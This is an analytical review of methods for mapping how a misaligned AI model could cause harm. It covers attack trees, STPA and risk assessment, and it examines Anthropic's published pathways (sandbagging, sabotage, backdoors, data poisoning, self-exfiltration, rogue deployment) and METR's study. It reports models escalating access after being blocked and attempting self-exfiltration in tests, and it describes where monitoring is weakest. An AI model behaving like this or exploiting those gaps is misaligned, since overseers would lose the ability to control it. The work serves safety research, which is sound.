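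Finally, the attacker's abilities and motives are uncertain. MATRA compares the attacker's skill with the skill a route requires, and leaves out attackers without a credible motive. With an AI model, motive is one of the questions a safety case is meant to settle, and the model may deliberately underperform on tests of its skill. Phuong and colleagues avoid the question by assuming a highly capable, hostile model. That assumption helps in designing safeguards but doesn't provide an estimate of how likely an attack is. They also point out some advantages for the defender, who can read the model's written reasoning, reset its memory and replay an incident to study it.

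Some attack paths run through people. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, consider a model that gets employees to act for it through incentives, persuasion or deception. A permission graph might record that an employee can approve a request, but not how easily a model could persuade them to. Someone would have to use judgement to add connections between the model and the employees it might manipulate.

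### Looking for failures of control

Attack trees and graphs trace the attacker's actions, whereas Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), used in aviation and other hazardous industries, examines the people and programs that are supposed to keep a system safe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a safety case that Korbak and colleagues had sketched earlier that year. The attacker in that safety case is the model, an agent of unknown trustworthiness that a hypothetical AI company uses for its own research and that might send confidential code outside the company.

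The analysis has four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, such as shutting the agent down, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Look for the causes.

In the third stage, the analyst asks what would happen if nobody took each control action, or if someone took it when they shouldn't, at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. For example, the company's security team might fail to shut the agent down, shut it down without cause, shut it down too late or keep it off for too long.

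Mylius then looked for reasons the team might act too late. In one scenario, the team notices an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish urgent research, and security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. In a third, a bug prevents the agent's memory from being wiped, and there is no check that the wipe worked. An attack tree could include all of these, but someone thinking through the agent's moves could easily miss the delayed shutdown, which depends on a human decision.

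Mylius concluded that STPA can reveal causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and that addressing them would strengthen the safety case. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because Korbak and colleagues did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Mylius also worked through only a small selection of the possible failures, so we can't infer from the study how many causes STPA itself would miss.

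*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees because these trace an accident to failed components and a clear triggering event, whereas people could lose control of an AI system gradually without either. They found someone in the public documents who can expand a model's use early but nobody with matching authority to cut it back, though such a person may exist without being mentioned publicly. They also expect different analysts to identify different sets of hazards from the same documents.

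### Putting probabilities on the routes

Unlike STPA, probabilistic risk assessment produces probabilities. Nuclear engineers use it to break an accident into smaller events, estimate the chance of each and combine the estimates using fault trees and similar diagrams. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to a 1975 study of American reactors. They consider it a poor fit for AI without significant changes because it relies on analysts broadly identifying the possible failures in advance. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that an AI system can create new ways to fail. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

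Their own version starts by classifying an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities to act, and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor works through these categories, tracing possible causes forward to harms and harms back to possible causes. This is meant to cover risks more systematically than picking familiar scenarios. The assessor then places each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity and records the assumptions behind it.

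The bands show how little anyone knows, but the uncertainty carries over into the total. If the band for every route spans a factor of ten, so does the band for the sum. The method also concerns harm to society at large, so its routes, unlike those in an attack graph, don't pass through particular accounts and machines.

Other researchers have estimated the risk from people who use AI to carry out cyberattacks, where the model is the attacker's tool. Jackson and colleagues describe a method in which analysts split an attack into steps, take a baseline from historical data and ask experts how much AI would change each step. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't yet work for loss of control, because they knew of no established way to split it into steps, no such catastrophe has happened from which to calculate a rate, and tests of propensity are immature.

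### No public map of a developer's own systems

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published an attack graph or full attack tree of its own systems with its model as the attacker. Researchers have drawn more general trees. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees to show how an AI far more intelligent than people might seize control from humanity, but it based them on published theories, not on a particular company's computers.

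The closest work from a developer is the taxonomy that Phuong and colleagues published in July 2026. They based it on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of the tactics and techniques human attackers use, and added tactics specific to an AI insider, drawn from theoretical reasoning about future models. An analyst using MATRA's approach could take techniques from this taxonomy in the second stage of building a tree, but would need the developer's internal diagrams for the third stage, matching those techniques to places in the system.

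A developer has good reason to keep the finished tree private, since it would show outside attackers where to look, so its absence from the public record is weak evidence about what developers do internally. But people in the field don't seem to regard the work as finished. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked AI security priorities for Gekker and colleagues, and they put modelling an AI's attacks on the systems that host it fifth for cost-effectiveness.

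## Which routes have developers published for their own models?

Anthropic has published lists of pathways for its own models since October 2025. It has revised the list three times, from nine pathways to eight, then six, then eight again. METR has studied one kind of route in depth at four companies, including Anthropic.

### The pathways

Six pathways have appeared in every version of Anthropic's list, and they fall into three pairs.

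One pair of routes involves sabotaging research. In diffuse sandbagging, the model does worse work than it could on many safety tasks. In targeted sabotage, it makes a few well-chosen changes, such as tampering with an important experiment to reverse its result. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added that the model might try to persuade staff that odd results were to be expected.

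Another pair of routes would help future misaligned models. A model could plant code backdoors, hidden weaknesses that later models would find easily but people would not. It could also poison its successors' training data so that they pursue an aim of its choosing in certain circumstances. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, excludes from this pathway cases where a successor picks up bad habits simply by learning from the older model's ordinary output, because the older model has not taken any misaligned action to cause them.

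The last pair of routes involves escape from safeguards. One is self-exfiltration, in which a copy of the model leaves Anthropic's computers and would then have to buy or steal computing power to keep running. The other is a persistent rogue internal deployment, in which an unmonitored copy runs on Anthropic's own computers for more than a few days. Anthropic counts shorter rogue deployments as targeted sabotage.

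Anthropic has listed and later dropped three other pathways. In the first, a model sabotages research at another AI developer. In the second, it influences a government by shaping the information that reaches decision-makers. In the third, it leaks Anthropic's confidential information onto the internet. A leak would mainly hurt Anthropic's competitive position, but Anthropic counted it as a contribution to catastrophic risk because it assumed that its own success makes an AI catastrophe less likely.

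The pathways overlap. A backdoor is dangerous mostly because it makes other pathways easier, and a rogue deployment could go on to sabotage research. Adding up the risks of the pathways counts some risk twice, so the sum overstates the total but still works as an upper limit. The overlap also makes it harder to say which pathway a particular incident belongs to.

### How the list has changed

| Pathway | October 2025: Opus 4 | February 2026: Opus 4.6 | April 2026: Mythos Preview | August 2026: Mythos 5 and Model 2 |
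|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Code backdoors for future models | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Self-exfiltration and independent operation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
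| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Listed | Dropped | – | – |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Listed | Listed | Dropped | Restored |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Listed | Listed | Dropped | Restored |
| **Number of pathways** | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| **Overall risk, in Anthropic's judgement** | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Low |

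Anthropic did not explain why it dropped leaks from its pathways in February. It used the same eight pathways in a company-wide risk report that month, so the omission was not a slip in one document. The change is a little surprising, because four months earlier Anthropic had considered leaks the pathway most likely to lead to a significant incident, if not a catastrophic one.

A change in how Anthropic defined sabotage may be part of the explanation. For Opus 4, it defined sabotage as any misaligned autonomous action that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. For Opus 4.6, it defined sabotage as a model using its access to "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" an organisation's systems or decision-making. Publishing a confidential document fits the newer definition less well than planting a bug does.

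Anthropic did give a reason for dropping the two pathways in April. It had released Mythos Preview only to a small set of customers, and it thought this reduced the risk from outside use enough to leave those pathways out. A wider release would undermine this reason, because it depends on the limited release and not on the model's character.

That seems to have happened next. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic noted that making another model, Fable 5, generally available had created "new pathways from which harm could arise". The August report included both outside pathways again, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It also covered Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not intend to release.

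Some headings stayed the same while their scope changed. In February, Anthropic included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In April, it excluded honest mistakes but included harm that a model causes as an unintended side effect of a misaligned action. If a model got round a restriction to finish its task and left a security weakness behind, this could count as a code backdoor under the April definition, even if the model was not trying to help a successor. A model that destroyed important results through an ordinary bug would have been in scope in February but not in April. Anthropic also began to refer to "significantly harmful" rather than catastrophic outcomes, so the overall ratings in the table do not all measure quite the same thing.

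Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing several cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the argument that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic said that its claims about the listed pathways still supported "very low", but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain of those claims.

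### Where escalation of access fits

Anthropic has never treated escalation of access, in which a model obtains permissions that nobody gave it, as a separate pathway. It mostly defines pathways by what the model would achieve, and extra access is usually a step towards something else. In an attack graph, escalation of access would be an intermediate fact with edges leading to several goals.

Rogue internal deployment is the route closest to a model gaining access it was not given. Anthropic's definition includes both a program with specially privileged access to the model and a complete copy of the model running on its own chips. Self-exfiltration may also require access that the model does not already have. A model that plants a code backdoor instead uses its existing access so that a later model can gain more.

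The April report also describes escalation that a model had actually carried out. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes gained further access within its working environment after being blocked. As far as Anthropic could tell, the model was trying to finish its task, and it showed no sign of an unexpected long-term goal. Anthropic still thought it possible, though unlikely, that an extreme case could amount to one of the pathways, for instance if the model started a rogue deployment to avoid a limit on its permissions.

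Because of this possibility, Anthropic counted lack of propensity as only a weak reason for confidence about rogue deployments for Mythos Preview, after counting it as moderate for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. It added a separate moderate reason, which was that it had no evidence Mythos Preview would go on to use a rogue deployment for harm, even if the model did start one to get a task done.

A model may not need to escalate its privileges. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but it already had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the pathways. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out any pathway on the basis of the model's limited permissions alone. That may be why escalation has no heading of its own. Without one, no single rating shows how likely Anthropic thinks escalation is.

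### How Anthropic scores a pathway

In the reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated every pathway but one as low, moderate or high on two scales. Frequency is how often the model would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe this way. Complexity is how difficult the hardest single action would be. (For sabotage at other AI developers, it wrote only that they varied.)

High frequency helps the defender because every misaligned action is another chance to notice something. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring catches one misaligned action in twenty. A single action would go unnoticed 95% of the time. If the chances are independent, a hundred actions would all go unnoticed with a probability of

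0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. Frequent misbehaviour in separate conversations would also require an aim that persisted from one conversation to the next, and Anthropic had looked for such aims without finding any. High complexity helps because a model attempting something near the limit of its abilities will probably make visible mistakes.

The pathways that require neither frequent nor complex actions are the hardest to dismiss on general grounds. Anthropic rated only leaks low on both frequency and complexity. A persistent rogue deployment would need moderate frequency and high complexity, since the model would have to launch it and then keep it useful and hidden.

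Anthropic then lists its reasons for confidence, which it calls mitigating factors. It rates each one strong, moderate or weak by how much it adds to overall confidence that the pathway poses no major risk, so the rating depends on the pathway as well as on how well the safeguard works. For targeted sabotage by Opus 4, Anthropic rated monitoring as moderate, partly because people could reverse most of the harm if they caught it reasonably soon. Catching even a small share of the attempts would probably be enough. The same monitoring would count for less on a pathway where one success did lasting damage.

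There is no formula for combining the factors, so a reader cannot work out whether two moderate ones outweigh a strong one. For Opus 4, Anthropic did not confidently rank the pathways by expected harm. The ratings also understate how much depends on the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic lists a limit as a factor only when it would directly stop the model, but these limits also support Anthropic's confidence in monitoring and in tests of the model's aims, because a less capable model is less able to fool either.

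In April 2026, Anthropic reorganised the assessment around whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed. It still described frequency and complexity in words but no longer graded them, and it rated no factor as strong on any pathway. The two earlier reports had each rated lack of propensity as a strong factor for three pathways: diffuse sandbagging, data poisoning and sabotage of government decisions.

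This happened even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. The model was more capable, including at some forms of concealment, so good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence about its aims. It also occasionally took concerning actions to get past obstacles. Anthropic still judged the overall risk to be very low, relying heavily on several moderate and weak reasons taken together.

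### Two pathways in detail

Diffuse sandbagging and self-exfiltration are almost opposites. One needs a great many easy actions, while the other begins with a few hard ones. Anthropic's main ratings for them changed as follows:

| Pathway and reason for confidence | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diffuse sandbagging** | | | |
| Lack of propensity | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
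| Limited reliance on the model | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Monitoring | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| **Self-exfiltration** | | | |
| Lack of propensity | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring and odds of detection | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Security of the weights | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Limited stakes | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Limited ability to operate alone | Moderate | Weak | Not listed |

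#### Diffuse sandbagging

A model needs little skill to sandbag, but to cause a catastrophe this way, it would have to sandbag very often without the gap between its performance on safety research and on other work growing large enough to prompt an investigation.

Anthropic's case against sandbagging has relied mainly on the model's aims, because deliberately poor work can look like an honest mistake. Large-scale sandbagging would need an aim that the model acted on repeatedly, and Anthropic thought it unlikely that Opus 4 or Opus 4.6 had one. It was less sure about Mythos Preview, but argued that rare, mild sandbagging might escape notice but would do little damage, and that frequent, severe sandbagging would probably have been noticed in trial use because researchers pay close attention to the quality of the model's work. This argument assumes that researchers can judge roughly how good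 the work should be, which gets harder as models take on work that people could not easily do themselves.

Anthropic also thought it unlikely that selective sandbagging by Opus 4 would more than triple the time needed to carry out an experiment or build a safeguard, because people still took part in every critical stage of safety research in 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic had raised the estimate to fourfold and downgraded this factor from moderate to weak.

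In April, Anthropic raised the factor back to moderate and changed its description from limited dependence on AI to limited trust in the model's reliability. Staff already reviewed the model's work and validated important results to catch honest errors, and those checks would also catch some dishonest ones. Anthropic kept the fourfold estimate but restricted it to projects that were the main priority of at least one employee. It also thought sandbagging was unlikely to lead such a project to a fundamentally wrong conclusion.

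In August, Anthropic again argued that it could probably contain the harm from sandbagging. thezvi agreed that people would probably catch conscious sandbagging in time, but thought they were less likely to catch a model that simply lacked motivation. thezvi thought this lack of effort already existed to some extent but was probably not yet a serious problem.

#### Self-exfiltration

Self-exfiltration has two stages. Copying the weights to an outside computer would take a few difficult and highly suspicious actions. Keeping the copy running would then take sustained work, since the model would have to find computing power and money without attracting attention. Anthropic thought this second stage was probably near or beyond the limits of all three models.

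The first stage could do harm even if the second failed. Anthropic pointed out in its report on Opus 4.6 that an outside computer might be less secure than its own computers, which could let criminals steal the copied weights and misuse them.

The evidence about propensity also differed between the stages. In automated tests of Opus 4, Anthropic saw attempts at self-exfiltration only in unusual contexts, after the tester had led the model over many turns to believe that this was the ethical choice. The model did not initiate an escape on its own, even in scenarios designed to make one look easy. In other tests, which began with the model already running on an outside server, it was very likely to continue pursuing whatever goals its instructions set and seemed unlikely to report that it had escaped. Anthropic rated lack of propensity as moderate overall, and that rating has not changed.

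The odds of detection fell from strong to weak in less than six months. Anthropic did not explain each step, but the wording of its reports suggests that the drop was largely due to the models' growing ability. It had expected Opus 4 to fail visibly much more often than succeed, but wrote only that Mythos Preview "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt".

Anthropic rated "limited stakes" as a moderate factor throughout, arguing that escape has relatively little potential to cause irreversible harm compared with most of the other pathways. It also suggested that the benefit of catching a model in the act arguably outweighs the damage a successful escape would do. The strength of this argument depends on what an escaped copy could do, and Anthropic had become less confident that a copy's abilities would be limited. It downgraded "limited ability to operate alone" from a moderate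 factor to a weak one, then dropped it from the list. One would expect the stakes to rise as that limit weakened, but the rating for limited stakes did not change.

thezvi raised a similar objection to the August report, in which Anthropic argued that it would probably detect and contain both self-exfiltration and rogue deployments. The blogger saw no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would be anything other than quite bad, and wanted better arguments that Anthropic could reliably prevent future escapes.

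### METR's study of four companies

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026) and took a different approach in its own study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally at the time. All four companies took part voluntarily. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used those models.

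METR focused its assessment on rogue deployments, which it defined as sets of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". This definition is broader than that of Anthropic's similarly named pathway, which requires the deployment to persist. METR then asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. Motive corresponds roughly to propensity, while means and opportunity together affect whether an attempt would succeed.

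80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes one part of the work, in which a participant had to imagine being an evil version of Claude and look for a way to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. This resembled the red teaming that security specialists use to find attack paths by hand.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them robust enough to withstand strong security and monitoring measures. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar study for late 2026. 80,000 Hours left out "plausibly" when it wrote that models now have all three, which makes a judgement about what METR could not exclude sound more like an established fact.

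METR's finding fits reasonably well with Anthropic's assessment from the same spring. Anthropic, too, had come to treat lack of propensity as at most a weak reason to expect no rogue deployment. The only reason for confidence it considered moderate was the lack of any sign that the model would use a rogue deployment for harm. The two assessments are not fully independent, since Anthropic gave METR information, but METR also looked at three other companies and reached a conclusion about all four.

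Concentrating on rogue deployments makes sense if most routes to catastrophe pass through one. Many could, because a model that has escaped monitoring can attempt many other things. But some of Anthropic's pathways do not need a rogue deployment. A model can sandbag on research, or add a few poisoned examples to a dataset, while doing work it was asked to do. METR also left indirect undermining of human control out of scope, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary. METR's conclusion therefore covers only one important route.

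### Other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have approached the same dangers mainly by testing what a model can do or tends to do, and they publish results in the system cards or model cards that accompany new models. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the policy behind its system cards, lists sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards as areas for further research. Google DeepMind's 2025 documents on Gemini 2.5 include tests of stealth and of situational awareness, meaning how well a model understands its own circumstances. xAI reported on Grok 4's honesty in the model's 2025 card.

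Results like these could support several entries on a list of routes, because a model that is poor at stealth is less likely to succeed at self-exfiltration or a rogue deployment. But a stealth score alone does not show how much poor stealth protects against either route, because that also depends on the company's internal permissions and safeguards. Anthropic's ratings are rough, but they connect the evidence to particular routes. METR's external study does some of this for OpenAI and Google, but xAI did not take part.

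## Can a list of routes be proved complete?

A developer can prove that a list of routes is complete, but only in a narrow sense. "Complete" can mean three things here:

- **Path completeness:** the list contains every path to the goal within a given system model.
- **Model completeness:** the system model contains every component, permission and action that matters.
- **Goal completeness:** the goals include every outcome bad enough to count.

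Suppose a museum lists every way a thief could get from the street to a painting through the doors and windows on its floor plan. The list may well have path completeness. But the floor plan may omit a ventilation shaft, and a list of ways to steal a painting doesn't cover a visitor who slashes one.

Only path completeness can be proved. Sheyner and his colleagues could prove it for their attack graphs because someone had written out the actions and starting conditions in full, so a program could search them. Model completeness requires comparing a description with a real company, whose software, staff and habits nobody has written out in full. An inspection can find things missing from the model, but it can't show that nothing else is missing. Goal completeness depends on foreseeing the bad outcomes and judging how bad they are, which no search of the model can do.

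### Checking a tree against a system model

Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, worked out how to test an attack tree for path completeness. They describe the system as a set of states and the possible moves between them. Each goal in the tree is a pair of conditions and stands for all the paths that begin in a state where the first condition holds and end in one where the second does.

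Call the set of paths that achieve a goal P, and the set that achieve its sub-goals, combined as the tree requires, S. Audinot and colleagues define four ways in which the two sets can agree:

- Meet: P and S have at least one path in common.
- Under-Match: every path in S is also in P, so achieving the sub-goals always achieves the goal.
- Over-Match: every path in P is also in S, so the sub-goals leave out no way of achieving the goal.
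- Match: P and S are the same.

Over-Match is path completeness for a single split. If every split in a tree has it, the tree covers every path to the goal at the top. Under-Match is enough for someone looking for a weakness, because any attack that satisfies the sub-goals will work. A defender choosing safeguards needs Over-Match. The tree may then include extra paths that don't reach the goal, which waste the defender's time but don't cause a real path to be missed.

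Their example is a building with a safe in its inner room. A burglar starts outside without keys and tries to get into that room undetected. Two locked doors lead in through an outer room, where a camera monitors the inner door. The inner room also has a window, which may be open or closed. The tree first separates break-ins that start with the window open from those that start with it closed. Every successful path in the model belongs to one of these two groups, so the split has the Match property.

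Audinot and colleagues then add a window in the roof and write both branches of the tree assuming that this window is shut. A burglar who climbs in through an open roof window achieves the goal without following either branch. The split still satisfies Under-Match but no longer satisfies Over-Match.

Suppose instead that the branches are defined without reference to the roof. A burglar on the roof then falls under "window closed", because the ordinary window is closed, so the split is complete again. But the gap has moved down a level. Every route under "window closed" involves switching off the camera, and a burglar who enters through the roof never goes near it.

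Any split into "X" and "not X" is complete in this way, since every path either involves X or doesn't. For example, a misaligned model that causes harm does so either by copying out its weights or in some other way. Adding "other" to any list of pathways makes it complete. But a safety case also needs a reason why each entry is unlikely to lead to harm, and an analyst has nothing to examine under "other". The split is useful only if a separate fact limits what "not X" could contain.

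Audinot and colleagues expect hand-drawn trees to have the Match property only rarely. Experts seldom know everything about a system, and they often reuse trees drawn for similar ones. They also tend to work from example scenarios, which gives them a tree with the Meet property. Meet is a weak property, since a tree could have it while leaving out nine routes in ten.

A program can check an OR split in time that grows polynomially with the number of states and moves, but each fact added to the model may double the number of states. *Attack trees: a notion of missing attacks* (Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for checking whether a system allows any attack that a tree lacks. In the paper's example, an analyst whose home alarm has to be switched off from outside may draw a tree for another building in which burglars always deal with the alarm before they enter. The tree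 then leaves out burglars who enter first and switch the alarm off within the time allowed. A program can find this omission if the system model includes an alarm with a delay. If the analyst made the same assumption in the model, the check would find nothing wrong because the tree and the model would agree.

### What nuclear engineers settled for

Nuclear engineers faced this problem long before attack trees existed. In 1953, General Electric's chief statistician at the Hanford weapons reactors proposed calculating the probability of a disaster from the chain of small failures that would lead to it. Eight months later, the company concluded that it couldn't get realistic answers, partly because its staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*).

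The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was a far bigger attempt. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of more than 50 people, and the final version appeared in October 1975. The team used event trees, which start from a mishap such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. Many of the estimates of how often those systems would fail came from fault trees.

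In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the WASH-1400 team argued from physics rather than trying to show that it had thought of every accident. Nearly all the radioactivity stays inside the fuel unless the fuel melts, and fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the plant removes. In the reactor core this can happen in two ways: the plant loses its cooling water, or the core's power exceeds what the cooling systems can carry away. The team also checked every place where a plant keeps fuel. It ruled out refuelling and shipping casks because the fuel would not melt there even in an accident, which left the core and the spent fuel pool.

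A split into "X" and "not X" is informative here. A large release of radioactivity either involves melted fuel or doesn't, and physics rules out almost every way it could happen without melted fuel.

The team's list of what might cause the fuel to melt was weaker. Its 1974 draft had no figure for large electrical fires, such as the one that broke out at the Browns Ferry plant. The final version put the chance of a core melt from such a fire at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, compared with about 5 in 100,000 from the internal failures it had analysed. For sabotage, the part of the study most like the problem of a misaligned model, the team had no method for estimating the probability of success. It argued only that the consequences could be no worse than those of the worst accident already in the study.

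Critics in Congress thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Hal Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged it "conceptually impossible" for event trees and fault trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. The standard they proposed instead was "reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted". Even then, they wrote, any result would remain open to revision and to doubt about its completeness.

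An omission counted as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. By that measure, a list is good enough if its routes account for more than half of the total risk.

The reviewers disagreed about whether the study met this standard. In its favour, nobody had found a new accident sequence since 1975 that would double the estimated risk. Reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough that early signs of any major unlisted accident might have begun to appear. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most, not by ten. Some had what the group called a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give such high confidence for a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

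In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after mechanical failures and operators' mistakes worsened a small loss of cooling water. The study had listed this type of accident and found that it mattered much more than people had thought. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, said some 40 years after the study that it had missed no important accident sequence. This is one expert's view in hindsight and doesn't measure what share of accident sequences the study missed.

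An AI developer has much less evidence. Most of the harm a misaligned model could do has no equivalent of the melting fuel, and each new model replaces the one that people have experience with. Anthropic does use an argument similar to the one from reactor-years, reasoning that if its earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, warning signs would have appeared in use. But it gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. A misaligned model, unlike a faulty pipe, could also wait for a good moment to cause harm. Anthropic accepts that such a model could, in principle, avoid doing anything noticeable for many months, though it thought this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6.

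### Harms that don't fit a path

Even a perfect search for attack paths would miss some harm, because not all harm takes the form of a path. Diffuse sandbagging is the clearest case. Suppose a model running 1,000 safety experiments would spoil 50 through honest mistakes, but spoils 80 if it sandbags. No single one of the extra 30 failures is the attack, and preventing any one of them would barely reduce the damage.

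An analyst could force this into an attack tree by deciding that 30 deliberately spoiled experiments are enough to cause serious harm. Any 30 of the 1,000 would then be a minimal attack set, and there are more than 10^57 such sets. The analyst could avoid listing them all by using a single node that requires "at least 30 of these 1,000", but the number 30 would be arbitrary because the damage probably grows gradually.

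It makes more sense to ask how much worse the work is than it should be. Anthropic's estimate of at most a fourfold delay is one such answer. The difficulty is knowing how well an honest model would have done. A reviewer who sees 80 failures can tell that 30 are suspicious only if they know that an honest model would have had 50.

An attack tree can also miss harm that arises as a side effect. It starts from the attacker's goal, but a model that gets round a restriction to finish its work may have no harmful goal. Anthropic thought that if Mythos Preview did put a security weakness into code, it would most likely do so to get past an obstacle in some other task. On that view, even code backdoors, which are a listed pathway, would most likely arise without a harmful goal.

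The analyst can partly solve this by defining the root as a state of the system, such as "the code contains a weakness that nobody has noticed". Every path to that state counts, whatever the model was trying to do. But the usual ways of ranking paths no longer work. The easiest attack matters most when the attacker is choosing how to do harm, but side effects occur wherever ordinary tasks run into obstacles, which might be on a roundabout path that no attacker would choose. Someone also has to think of the harmful state beforehand, so this approach still depends on goal completeness.

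A more capable model can also take actions that the analyst never included. In the example of the building with the safe, adding a move through the roof created a new route. Adding an action to a system model never removes a path, and it may create a path to a goal that previously had none. A proof that the list of paths is complete therefore no longer applies once the attacker can take a new action.

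The analyst may have had good reasons for leaving the action out. Anthropic knew of weaknesses in its after-the-fact monitoring but thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to be able to exploit them, because the model did not know about them and had no feedback to learn from. Someone modelling a more capable successor would have to put back the actions that exploit these weaknesses. They would also have to add any actions that only the successor could discover, which is hardly possible in advance.

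### Guarding the places all routes must cross

A defender can reply that listing every route is unnecessary. The Reactor Safety Study did not need every accident that could melt the fuel in order to know that a large release required melted fuel. If all routes to a harm cross the same point, the defender can guard that point and ignore the rest of the map. Let B be a set of states that every route must cross. Then

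P(harm) ≤ P(the model reaches B)

If every route to harm passes through B, and the chance of reaching B is at most 1 in 10,000, then the chance of harm is also at most 1 in 10,000, no matter how many routes there are. The defender can't get that figure by adding up the probabilities of the known routes into B, because the sum would leave out the unknown ones. The defender needs evidence about a safeguard that works at B however the model got there.

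Self-exfiltration comes closest to meeting this condition. Whatever a model does beforehand, its weights have to leave the developer's computers. Suppose the developer limits outgoing data to a thousandth of the weights' total size per day. Copying them all would then take 1,000 days, whether or not the route was listed. This assumes that the limit covers every way out and that the model cannot lift it. Both assumptions concern model completeness, so the problem remains, but it is much smaller because knowing every way out is easier than knowing everything that could happen inside.

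Most pathways have no such physical crossing, and developers rely on a looser version of the reply, that the same safeguards deal with whole classes of similar routes. For example, if people carefully review every change to the code, it doesn't matter much whether the list includes every reason a model might have for planting a weakness there.

The looser version works less well when a safeguard is uneven. Anthropic reviews security-relevant code much more consistently than early-stage research code. It also expects monitoring to be less effective when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results than in other parts of research. So monitoring can apply to an unlisted route and still probably miss an attempt. Monitoring may well be weakest on unlisted routes, since people tend to design it around the routes they have thought of.

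This version is most convincing when the harm is reversible, as Anthropic thinks most targeted sabotage would be. If staff caught one attempt, they would look for similar ones and could add a missing route to the list before the damage became permanent. If the harm is irreversible, the discovery comes too late, and Anthropic considers after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for such cases.

A model must also attempt any deliberate route, so evidence that it lacks the propensity for harm can count against unlisted routes too. But this evidence partly depends on the list. Anthropic acknowledges that an assessment generally cannot cover every situation a model might meet in use. It took some reassurance from a trial period inside the company, which probably gave Mythos Preview opportunities relevant to all the listed pathways. Good behaviour in that trial is weaker evidence about an unlisted pathway,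 because nobody could check whether the model had the chance to take it.

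## How much do such lists miss in practice?

Measuring how much a list of pathways misses requires a complete list to compare it with, and nobody has one for misaligned models. Researchers in software security and healthcare have estimated omissions in their own fields by comparing people's lists with an expert answer key or with each other, and by their figures a typical list left out more than it contained.

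### Students with a checklist

STRIDE is Microsoft's method for finding security threats to software. It is named after the six kinds of threat it covers: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram of the system, then goes through a checklist of threats for each part. The checklists closely resemble small attack trees.

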